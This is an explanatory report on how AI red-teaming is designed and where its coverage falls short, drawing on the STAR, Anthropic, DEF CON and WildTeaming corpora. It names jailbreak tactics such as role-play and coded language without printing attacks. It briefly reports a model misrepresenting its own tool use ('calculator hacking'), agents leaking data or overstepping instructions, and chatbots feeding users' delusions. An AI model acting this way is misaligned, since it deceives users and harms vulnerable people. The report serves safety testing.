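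The red-teamers worked from parameterised instructions, which a program generates by filling a template with randomly chosen settings. Each set of instructions had up to five settings:

- a rule from the developer's safety policy for the chatbot to break
- a level of hostility, from low to high
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer picked before starting
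- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

In one published example, the red-teamer had to pose as someone looking for facts and explanations and use any means they could think of to get the chatbot to help with access to physically dangerous goods or activities.

Because the program combined the settings at random, the researchers could check afterwards which ones were associated with failures, without collecting new attacks for each question. But the number of combinations grows quickly. *STAR* had 15 target groups: four by race, three by gender and eight that combined the two. Testing each group under both rules at three levels of hostility makes 90 combinations, and 50 attacks for each would total 4,500, more than half the corpus. The researchers also limited the settings to five because people can keep only so many in mind at once.

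### Four corpora on one map

The researchers then sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: their own corpus, the Anthropic corpus, the 2023 DEF CON event, and 2023 conversations in which users of a proprietary model flagged its behaviour as undesirable. They embedded the conversations, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP and grouped them into 20 clusters, which reviewers named by hand.

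The table gives the share of each source that fell into some of these clusters. Three rows combine clusters on related subjects.

| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
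| Crime and help with malicious acts (2 clusters) | 2.1% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Racism, gender bias and hate (3 clusters) | 5.9% | 14.9% | 7.1% | 51.4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data (2 clusters) | 3.4% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 0.4% |
| Conversations in the sample | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

The clusters for advice and for images and software contain 1,380 of the 3,165 flagged conversations (44%), but only 21 of the 3,767 Anthropic attacks (0.6%), 27 of the DEF CON conversations (0.7%) and 52 of *STAR*'s own conversations (1.3%).

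The red-team attacks are about as varied as the flagged conversations, but they mostly concern different subjects. By the entropy measure described earlier, the Anthropic attacks are as varied as an even spread over 10.7 of the 20 clusters, DEF CON's over 12.7 and *STAR*'s over 9.8, compared with 11.4 for the flagged conversations.

The overlap between two corpora is the smaller of their shares in each cluster, summed over all clusters. It is 100% for identical distributions and 0% for corpora with no clusters in common. The flagged conversations overlap 30% with the Anthropic attacks, 31% with *STAR* and 45% with DEF CON. About a quarter of the DEF CON overlap comes from the cluster on refusals and AI training.

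Most of the attacks in *STAR* were on the subjects its instructions assigned, and just over half were on racism, gender bias and hate. The researchers concluded that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones, and that structured ones let a developer choose the subject. The counts fit that conclusion, but they also show that a developer who assigns the wrong subjects will miss the same failures as one who assigns none.

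### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Users could flag anything they disliked, including broken code, a dull recommendation or a refusal, so the flagged conversations are not a sample of harms. Two clusters that reviewers named for refusals or an inability to respond contain 515 of the flagged conversations, or 16%. The published table doesn't separate dangerous advice from merely disappointing advice, so it's unclear how many of the 954 conversations about advice involved real harm. Flagging also misses harms that users didn't notice.

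Users of many AI systems can upload documents, but *STAR*'s red-teamers could not, which may explain some of the missing conversations about images and software. With that cluster removed, advice still accounts for 35% of the remaining flagged conversations, compared with 0.5% of the Anthropic attacks.

The organisers' choices explain much of DEF CON's distribution. *STAR* describes DEF CON's instructions as more open-ended than its own, but DEF CON participants chose from 21 set tasks. Extracting a hidden credit card number was especially popular, so it isn't surprising that a quarter of the DEF CON conversations concerned passwords and personal or financial data.

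The embeddings may also exaggerate the differences because they include the models' replies. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style between users and red-teamers may have had a similar effect. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a more than twentyfold gap in advice.

### Tactics in real conversations

Some users try to get around a model's safeguards without anyone asking them to. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected such attempts from two public sets of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched every prompt for these and new tactics and found 105,438 instances, which the researchers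 grouped into 5,688 clusters.

GPT-4 found an average of 6.26 tactics per prompt in the chat logs, compared with 1.77 in a sample of 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset for safety training. Coded language, fictional characters and role-play were among the most common themes in the logs. Role-play was missing from the 2022 Anthropic corpus. The logs also contained tactics that earlier research had not systematically documented, such as presenting harm as humour.

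Two features of the method favoured the chat logs. The filter kept only prompts that had worked on a model, and successful prompts may well combine more tactics than the average attempt. The list of tactics also includes a polite tone and requests for a particular output format, which many people use without trying to evade anything. The number of clusters is an even weaker basis for comparison, because the HH-RLHF sample, which produced 66, was about one thirty-fourth the size of the chat-log sample.

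The two chat logs overlap surprisingly little. LMSYS-Chat-1M produced 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, with 5,688 distinct clusters between them. If the clustering treated both logs alike, they shared 741 clusters, about 29% of those from LMSYS. Some of the rest are probably small variations on a shared tactic, but the result suggests that prompts from one service miss many of the methods people use on another.

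Real users' hostile requests are less varied in subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, tested 200 harmful prompts. The researchers balanced 140 across 14 harm types and drew the other 60 from LMSYS-Chat-1M to reflect real use. Even with a cap on each harm type, 44 of those 60 concerned hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation. None concerned elections, specialised advice or weapons of mass destruction.

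Collecting hostile requests from real chats can add tactics, but it does little to fill the gap in coverage of advice, because researchers select conversations where the user asked for something harmful. The gap carries over into later work such as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which built automated attacks from 13,311 tactics in the WildTeaming data. WildChat also dates from 2023 and 2024, before many people used AI agents.

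### Bad advice to ordinary users

Red-teamers probably miss bad advice mainly because they are told to make a chatbot misbehave, so they usually start with a harmful request. A user who gets dangerous advice may have asked a reasonable question and been unable to check the answer. The advice may also be dangerous because of what it omits, as in the clinical tests mentioned earlier.

Taxonomies reinforce the problem even when they include advice. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks in African languages, uses ten categories from the older benchmark JailbreakBench. One is expert advice, which the researchers define as requests for medical, legal or financial advice "framed in ways that could lead to harm" without qualified oversight. This definition depends on the request's wording, so a plain question that gets a dangerous answer may not fit it.

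Who writes the tests also matters. Röttger and colleagues found that 70 of the 144 safety datasets they reviewed were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and that very few contained natural conversations with users.

Better instructions can close part of the gap. Medicine and wellness made up 14% of *STAR*'s sample and about 4% of each of the other samples, because some of *STAR*'s instructions assigned rules that covered medical topics. Medical professionals also judged the replies, since a red-teamer without that training could miss a dangerous answer. However, the broader cluster for advice and recommendations stayed almost empty, even though the instructions told people to imitate ordinary uses. The red-teamers were still trying to break a rule and did not need the information they asked for.

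### Harms that build up over long conversations

Some harms develop through a relationship with a chatbot over many conversations, even if no single reply looks alarming. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 19 chat logs that users or their relatives shared because they considered the experience psychologically harmful. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged or helped create. The researchers sought out people who reported harm, so the logs show how these cases develop but not how common they are.

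Red-teamers are unlikely to find delusional spirals because of how developers set the task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns what a user would do with it. In a delusional spiral, there may be no clear point to end the exercise, and much of the harm lies in what the person comes to believe. A paid red-teamer can act out a false belief for an hour, but can't show how a vulnerable person would respond after weeks of agreement from a chatbot.

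The interface and researchers' habits also make it harder to find harms that develop over sustained use. Only one of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had explicitly set out to study attacks over several turns. *STAR*'s conversations were longer than most, but each red-teamer still began with a new topic and no history with the chatbot. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends using scenarios that capture sustained use and looking for long-term effects, such as changes in users' behaviour, as well as harmful replies.

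### Harms in languages other than English

Recruitment is the main reason for this language gap, since people can only write good attacks in languages they know well. *STAR* tested its chatbot only in English. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 10 of the 144 datasets were only in Chinese, one each was in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French, and another 16 combined English with other languages.

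One of those datasets covers 106 languages, but its test cases are automatic translations from English. A translated attack can show that a safeguard fails in Swahili, but it can't reveal a harm that only a Swahili speaker would think of, because an English speaker chose the subject.

Sorting new attacks into old categories can also hide what is new about them. *TukaBench* classified 343 attacks from the AfriJail set by JailbreakBench's ten categories, which follow OpenAI's usage policies. Each attack was labeled only with its dominant harm, so a request for instructions to make a weapon for a domestic dispute counted as physical harm. This rule is sensible for comparing benchmarks, but the counts no longer show the local circumstances that the attacks were meant to capture, even though the right people wrote them.

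### Harms to particular groups

A developer may test every group on a list and still miss a failure that affects people who belong to two of them. In *STAR*, a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender explained the chatbot's failures better than one that treated them separately (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech about any single race or gender, but it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. The researchers call their tests of individual combinations exploratory, so those tests need repeating.

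The coverage gaps in *STAR* come partly from its taxonomy and partly from who took part. Its categories cover four racial groups in the United States and three genders. The researchers left out combinations with religion, age, disability and sexual orientation to avoid overloading red-teamers. They suggest that developers elsewhere could replace race with a category such as caste. They also recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than planned, so attacks on those groups were less common than intended. A later section covers whether it helps to match red-teamers to the groups they target.

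Red-teamers also need to know who uses the system. Ren and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely had direct contact with users. One described the vulnerable users as teenagers "whose psychological status can be impacted", and another as the customers of an e-commerce platform. Neither description gives a red-teamer much idea of what to try.

### Subjects that the law restricts

Child sexual exploitation was one of the three main subjects among the harmful LMSYS prompts, yet reviewers tagged child abuse relatively rarely in the Anthropic corpus. Many countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, and a safety purpose may not be a defence. A developer therefore can't simply pay people to try to get such images from an image generator. The law on written material varies more between countries.

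Even where testing is legal, many people would refuse the work, and developers have good reason not to press them. This gap is partly the result of a sensible decision, unlike the neglect of advice. The developer still needs another way to test the safeguard, and shouldn't treat a lack of successful attacks as evidence that it works.

### Code, files and tools

Conversations about images and software made up 13.5% of the flagged sample and at most 0.3% of any red-team corpus. The most likely cause is the interface, since people can't test a feature that the testing tool lacks. Researchers' choices about scope can also hide the gap. Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out datasets for code generation and for models that handle images, so readers can't tell from their review whether other researchers have filled the gap.

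Tools also allow new kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, describes one that appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. This misleads the user about what the model did, but a red-teamer working from a list of harmful subjects would have no reason to look for it.

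### Failures that need no attack

Calculator hacking appeared in ordinary use, and Williams and colleagues developed a method for finding such failures before release. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then looks for misbehaviour and estimates how often it will occur. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

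The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had previously caused failures. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts, which is close to chance. Both figures cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the challenging prompts did not test for other misbehaviour. Across all the tracked categories, the replayed conversations were right 84% of the time.

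Challenging prompts resemble a red-team corpus in that people selected them because they were likely to make a model fail. They are useful for checking old weaknesses, but a new model may fail in other ways. The comparison did not include attacks written by red-teamers, so it is only indirect evidence about human red-teaming.

For GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because the model misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The method also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. They also excluded conversations with attached files, so the replays leave out some of the situations that *STAR*'s red-teamers could not test.

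Researchers outside the company can't see its private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations instead, their predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but much less reliable than replaying the private conversations.

Researchers can also observe ordinary people using a system. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend red-teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out how common they are in regular use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has piloted this combination, along with model testing, on seven applications from five organisations in three scenarios, including a meal planner (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). NIST expects the field tests to show what content people encountered,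 how often an interaction helped or harmed them, and which people it affected, none of which a red-teamer's attack can show.

AI agents make the problem harder because they can take unauthorised actions while doing a legitimate job, such as leaking sensitive information or making a damaging change. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often trigger misaligned behaviour. Such behaviour arises from the task and interface together. A red-teamer who types hostile requests into a chat window gives the agent no files to delete, no broken tool to work around and no long assignment in which to overstep its instructions.

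Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent. At first, another model trying to identify the real record picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The simulations therefore looked realistic to a model, but this doesn't show that they reproduce every condition in which an agent might fail.

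Replaying past conversations is still likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, replaying 1 million gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Old conversations may also never trigger a failure that depends on a new capability. For such cases, Williams and colleagues recommend other forms of testing, including tests that deliberately make failure more likely. Human red-teamers can help if developers give them the same tools, files and long assignments that the agent will have in use.

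## How instructions, examples and earlier attacks steer red-teamers

Red-teamers usually read a page of instructions, often with a few examples, and many have seen attacks that other people posted or won prizes with. Anchoring is the influence of these examples and earlier attacks on what a red-teamer tries next. If anchoring is strong, a developer who gives everyone the same examples will collect attacks that cluster around those examples, however many people take part.

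Earlier attacks are easy to find. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models in public, reports that attacks appeared, mostly on social media, within hours whenever a major company released a new model. A few very active users kept collections of attacks, and other people, including developers who urgently needed red-teamers, turned to these for examples. Those users' habits may therefore have spread to many later attacks. Contest entrants also reuse winning attacks, but prizes for quantity would give them a reason to do so even without anchoring.

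### Design fixation

Design fixation is the tendency to carry features of an example into one's own design. Jansson and Smith demonstrated it in 1991 with problems that included a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. All participants received a problem, but only half also received a picture of an example design. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* recounts that people who had seen the example used its features unusually often in their own designs, and that this held for four different problems.

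The example designs contained deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the brief. *Studying design fixation with a computer based task* reports that people repeated the flaws even when the instructions told them to avoid those features. Developers try to limit anchoring among red-teamers in much the same way. Anthropic's 2022 instructions, for example, asked workers to make up their own topics instead of relying on the examples. If the design research carries over, that request may have had little effect.

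Design fixation may not carry over to red-teaming. Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and some of the apparent fixation was closely related to how familiar people already were with existing designs. In one repetition, mechanical engineers copied the example and industrial designers did not. Training therefore seems to matter, but the design studies don't show whether security professionals would copy more or less than crowdworkers.

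Red-teamers can also write attacks that resemble an example without copying it. People asked for ideas tend to produce common ones, so if the example is a common idea, many would have thought of it anyway. A red-teamer who sees an example about racist jokes and then asks for a racist joke may have already planned to. To measure anchoring, researchers need a comparison group that saw no example.

Red-teamers who copy an example also see at once whether the model refuses. Designers in these experiments got no such feedback, since copying a leaky spout on paper didn't show them that it leaked. Refusals could push red-teamers away from the example, and a success could make them stick to it more closely.

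### Annotators who copy the instructions

Writing attacks for pay resembles the work of crowdworkers who write questions to train and test language models. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets of such questions. The instructions contained 8.4 examples on average. The most common word pattern in each dataset's examples appeared, on average, in 73% of those examples and 61% of the questions that workers wrote. The researchers call this repetition of patterns from the instructions "instruction bias".

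The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Pattern | Share of examples | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (event duration) | "How long ..." | 100% | 88% |
| DROP | "How many" points, yards, years and so on | 70% | 63% |
| QUOREF | "What is the name ..." | 36% | 60% |
| MultiRC | "What is ...", "What did ..." and so on | 14% | 42% |

The MultiRC row shows why these figures overstate copying. Only one of its seven examples began with the dominant pattern, yet 42% of the test questions did, probably because it is a natural way to begin a question. The QUOREF pattern is more specific and harder to explain without the examples. Parmar and colleagues also point out that datasets for similar tasks had different dominant patterns, each related to its own instructions.

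Their small experiment is better evidence. They asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with or without examples. "How long" accounted for 68% of the duration questions with examples and 38% without. For the QUOREF task, "What is the name" accounted for 32% with examples and 8% without. The students also used fewer question patterns with examples, 4 instead of 10 for the duration task and 5 instead of 9 for QUOREF.

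The sample was only ten people, and the paper does not report how they were divided between the two versions. They were also researchers who probably knew how such datasets work, so crowdworkers might copy more or less than they did. Still, the gaps are large, and the comparison isolates the effect of the examples, which the 14 datasets cannot do.

Copying affected the models trained on the questions. When Parmar and colleagues trained smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the models had an average F1 score of 55.9 on other questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. Larger models scored 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions narrowed both gaps. A test drawn from the same corpus therefore makes a model look somewhat better than it is, because most of the test questions follow the pattern the model learned. Developers face the same risk when they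 train and test safety on attacks collected with the same examples.

More examples would not necessarily help. ClariQ's instructions contained 18 of them, and its workers used the dominant pattern even more often than the examples did. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random sample. They also recommend checking for repeated patterns during collection, while researchers can still change the instructions.

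### What Anthropic's workers saw

Feffer and colleagues reprint the instructions Anthropic used in 2022, which gave workers four example topics. Workers could ask the assistant about people from different cultures to see whether it repeated stereotypes, draw it off topic into inappropriate remarks, ask for help with something illegal like robbing a bank, or get it to discuss a subject as an extremist would.

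The resulting corpus resembles the examples in some ways. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common tags, and many of the labels on the researchers' map concern crimes such as theft. But untrained people might have chosen these subjects anyway, and nobody collected attacks under the same conditions without the examples.

The fourth example, which asks a model to speak as an extremist, is evidence against strong anchoring. It is close to role-play, yet the researchers reported no role-play attacks in the corpus. Workers may have ignored the example, or the researchers may have counted only requests to play an outright villain as role-play.

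### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues study instructions in more detail than anyone else. For their review of 228 exercises and methods, three of them read overlapping parts of the material, noted how the instructions differed and grouped the differences into thirteen dimensions.

| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one named risk |
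| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, one line, or detailed categories |
| Expertise | None required, or a professional licence |
| System under attack | A chat window, or an agent with access to other systems |
| Permitted actions | Strict limits, or an order to ignore ethical limits |
| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting |
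| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or a score during the attack |
| Format | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Time and attempts | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a fixed number of attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each person separately |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes, or an appeal to help make AI safer |

Task rules can discourage a tactic without mentioning it. Xu and colleagues limited each message to the Facebook chatbots to 30 words, which left little room for an elaborate scenario. One Asia-Pacific competition gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of turns, so entrants had a reason to avoid tactics that build up slowly. A developer who finds few attacks of either kind in a corpus should check the rules before concluding that people didn't think of them.

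Human red-teamers usually receive a goal and a list of things they must not do, sometimes with suggested topics or strategies, while automated attackers are usually given a role to play and told that ethical limits do not apply.

### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

To find out which differences matter, Feffer and colleagues ran a simulation. It had five steps:

1. They took the instructions from five real exercises with people, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.
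2. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions.
3. The same model followed each set to write 100 attacks and improved them over several tries.
4. The researchers ran the attacks against five openly available models, which made 22,500 attacks.
5. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

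Faulty replies reduced the total to 20,812. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Level of detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |

The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary that may trigger a refusal. They think short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge, and long ones supply material for a convincing scenario. Medium-length instructions may restrict the attacker without giving it enough useful material.

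### Why the effect of examples is uncertain

The examples and definitions came with the original instructions rather than being assigned at random, so the comparison is between exercises that also differed in many other ways. Only the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute instructions had examples. If those two worked better for some other reason, such as their tone or subject, the comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to the examples. Although the model wrote thousands of attacks, the comparison rests on only five sets of original instructions.

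The researchers repeated the simulation with a stronger attacker, a proprietary model they don't name, and the results depended on whether their analysis allowed for other differences between the five originals. With that allowance, the overall tests no longer found a significant effect of examples (p = 0.083) or definitions (p = 0.182). Both became highly significant only after the researchers dropped it. They did so because each original either had examples or did not, which makes the effect of examples hard to separate from the effect of other differences between the originals. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about the effect of examples in general.

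The researchers controlled one kind of example in the simulation. The medium- and high-detail instructions named the same harm with the same definition, but the high-detail version added one specific case. For physical harm, the medium version named loss of life and the high version added a request for instructions to make a particular poison. Adding the case raised the success rate from 16.0% to 22.7% for psychological harm, lowered it from 18.9% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy, and made little difference for physical harm (13.1% and 12.5%). These results are less consistent than the headline figures for examples, though a single case of a harm isn't the same as a worked attack.

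The effect of length is also uncertain, because length depends largely on the original instructions. KAIST's had 73 words and the UK AI Security Institute's had 373. Long instructions had the higher raw rate, but short ones did better after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Against the proprietary model alone, length made no significant difference.

### The choice of harm and the choice of model

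Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the model under attack influenced the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure. A typical shift from one kind of harm to another changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical shift from one model to another by a factor of 1.31.

If the success rate starts at about 17%, roughly the average in the simulation, multiplying the odds of success by 1.24 raises it to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. Two teams that test the same model could therefore report noticeably different rates because one asked about physical harm and the other about psychological harm. Part of the reason is that safety training works better on some subjects than others. Attacks about physical harm had the lowest success rate of the three.

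This near-equality depends on which models the researchers compared. The five targets were all openly available models, and attacks succeeded against them at fairly similar rates. When the researchers added the proprietary model, the typical shift between models grew from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7, because that model resisted attacks much better. The choice of harm then looks small beside the choice of model, but it still matters to a developer testing a single system, who can change the instructions but not the model.

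The four features of the instructions explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the original instructions, the kind of harm and the model raised this to about 10%. Chance and the specific wording of each attack probably account for much of the rest.

### What the simulation can't show about people

The attackers were language models, so the simulation doesn't measure anchoring in people. A model can copy an example closely because its training rewards predicting similar text. A person may get bored, want to be original, or draw on their own bad experience with a chatbot. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with people, which they hope to encourage. They found little earlier work on how instructions affect crowdworkers who attack AI systems.

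The study also measured success rather than diversity, so we can't tell from the 7-point gap in success whether the example made the attacks more or less varied. The example could have raised success by leading every attacker to use the same effective tactic, which would make the corpus more repetitive, or by giving attackers the confidence to try new subjects, which would make it more diverse.

The researchers could check this without rerunning the simulation. They have at least 100 attacks for each set of instructions and offer the data to other researchers on request. Comparing the Vendi scores of attacks written with and without the specific case would show whether the case narrowed what the model tried. The result would still be about a model, but it would give researchers a prediction to test on people.

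Some evidence suggests that showing people suggested test cases can widen their tests. In a study of 16 people improving the instructions for an AI application, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) compared a simpler tool with one that suggested inputs the current instructions might handle badly. People who used the tool with suggestions built larger and richer sets of tests. They were not red-teaming, and the tool also proposed cases similar to any failure they found, which could have narrowed their attention. But the suggestions changed as the work went on, unlike a fixed list of examples, which stays the same for everyone.

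Researchers could test the effect of examples on red-teamers directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would randomly assign people to four versions of the same task: no examples, the same four examples for everyone, a newly drawn set of four examples for each person, and a live feed of other people's successful attacks. Everyone would attack the same model for the same hourly pay. After removing near-copies, the researchers would compare the diversity and coverage of equal numbers of attacks from each group.

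The number of people would matter more than the number of attacks, because attacks by the same person tend to be alike. Suppose each of 100 people writes 20 attacks, and two attacks by the same person have a correlation of 0.3 on the measure of interest. The 2,000 attacks would then carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. With only a handful of prolific red-teamers per group, differences in personal habits could easily look like an effect of the examples.

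### Paying for failures that nobody has found

Instructions can ask for variety, but pay may discourage it. None of the incentives that Feffer and colleagues list rewards finding a new kind of failure. The 2025 agent contest came close by offering prizes for being first to break a model, but those prizes partly reward speed and apply to behaviours the organisers had already chosen.

A developer could instead reduce the bonus each time someone finds a failure of the same type. For example, the first success in a combination of harm type and tactic could earn $10, the next $5, the next $2.50, and so on. Someone who fills in one template 260 times would earn less than $20, compared with $390 to $494 under Anthropic's 2022 rates. The same person would earn $100 for a first success in each of ten combinations. An hourly wage would provide income to people who look in unexplored areas and find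 nothing.

How well a bonus for new attacks works depends on how the developer decides what is new. If a program compares embeddings, people can earn the bonus by rewording an old attack until its similarity score falls below the threshold. If the developer uses a list of attack types, people have no reason to look for harms outside it unless the bonus also covers attacks that fit no type. Human reviewers would handle both cases better but cost more. A bonus for novelty alone would also attract odd but harmless attacks, so the developer would have to set a minimum severity.

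Rewarding novelty may also increase anchoring. To avoid repeating earlier attacks, red-teamers need to know what others have tried, and the simplest way to tell them is to show them those attacks. The design experiments suggest that they may then copy what they are trying to avoid. A developer could instead hide earlier attacks and tell red-teamers only after they submit an attack whether someone had already found that type. Red-teamers would waste some effort on duplicates, but earlier attacks wouldn't influence their first ideas.

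### Open-ended instructions or assigned targets

People who run red-teaming exercises often disagree about the purpose of red-teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners' disciplinary backgrounds influenced whether they saw it as exploration or classification. Those who see it as exploration tend to prefer open-ended instructions, while those who see it as classification want enough attacks in every category.

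A list of targets limits red-teaming to harms its writers already know about. Open-ended instructions make it easier for red-teamers to report harms the developer didn't think of, and let them use their own knowledge, such as local slang or the workings of an unusual job.

Telling people to be creative does not always produce variety. Creativity research reviewed by Feffer and colleagues found that the instruction can help, but its effect depends on the task and the other instructions. Anthropic's workers were told to be creative and still wrote many attacks from templates.

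Assigning targets fills known gaps better than letting red-teamers choose their own. In the invented corpus of 10,000 attacks described at the start, 41% were plain requests for hate speech, and 21 of the 30 combinations were empty. If the developer bought 2,000 more attacks and red-teamers chose as before, about 820 would be plain requests for hate speech. If the developer instead spread the 2,000 attacks evenly across the empty combinations, each would get about 95. If the model complied with 2% of the attacks in a combination, 95 independent attacks would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one failure.

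When targets are assigned, the developer also knows how many attempts each one received, which makes a low success rate easier to interpret. Without assignment, the developer can't easily tell whether people found no failures in an area despite trying hard or because they avoided it.

Assigned targets depend on someone choosing them well. *STAR*'s targets produced many attacks on the subjects its designers chose, but almost none on advice. Targets can also be too specific. In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, the strongest openly available model complied with 13.9% of attacks when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% when they named loss of life. A team that tested only the narrower target would have overestimated the model's safety.

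Open-ended and assigned red-teaming find different things, so a developer with enough money should use both, starting with open-ended work without examples. This records what people think of unprompted, and the developer can then assign targets in the areas they didn't cover. Reversing the order could anchor the open-ended attacks to the assigned list, because red-teamers can't forget examples or categories they have already seen. If the same people can't do both, separate groups can.

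Practical advice already combines the methods, but often in a different order. Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety*, a beginner's guide by someone who built a red team at Google, has readers define the harms first, then create testing personas and a library of prompts, and only then explore. Beginners probably need this structure, but experienced teams could try exploring before they use the prompt library.

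Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, likewise propose libraries of scenarios and role prompts for red-teamers. Such a library could widen coverage if each person gets a different scenario, or narrow it if everyone starts with the same few. The developer could draw a different random selection for each person, as Parmar and colleagues suggest for examples.

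Whichever method they use, developers should record which instructions, examples and earlier attacks each red-teamer saw. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate means little without knowing what instructions the red-teamers received, and the same is true of a diversity score. Keeping the record takes very little effort. If developers also varied the examples at random, they could test whether people anchor on them while collecting attacks as usual.

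## Differences in skill, and whether paying experts widens coverage

Red-teamers given the same instructions differ greatly in how much they write and how often they succeed. If a few people write most of a corpus, its coverage depends heavily on what those few think of. Developers can hire experts, who often succeed, but a high success rate doesn't mean they try a wider range of harms.

### A few people write most of the attacks

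In the 2022 Anthropic corpus, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers (15%) wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. These 50 averaged about 620 attacks each, and the others about 28. Applying the entropy measure used earlier for harm types to the crowdworkers gives a diversity equivalent to 116 people writing equal shares. This calculation assumes equal output within each group, so the real figure is lower because output varied within the groups too.

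Ganguli and colleagues let workers complete further sets of five conversations, so the number of attacks per worker partly reflects who wanted more of this work. If the researchers had limited each worker to 100 attacks, they would have collected at most about 12,800, a third of the actual total, and would have had to recruit many more people to make up the difference.

### Separating skill from volume and from the target

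A prolific red-teamer may not be skilled. Someone who writes 600 attacks and succeeds with 10% of them adds 60 successes to a corpus, while someone who writes 30 and succeeds with 60% adds 18.

Success rates can mislead too, because workers attacked different models. Ganguli and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the effects of the person and the target together. In simplified form:

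lowest harmlessness score = level for the model attacked + effect of the planned topic + effect of the platform + worker's own effect + chance

Suppose two workers both average −0.5, where lower scores are more harmful. The first attacked a model with a typical score of −1 and so did half a point worse than expected. The second attacked a model with a typical score of 0.5 and so did a full point better than expected. The method can adjust for these differences between models because many workers attacked each one.

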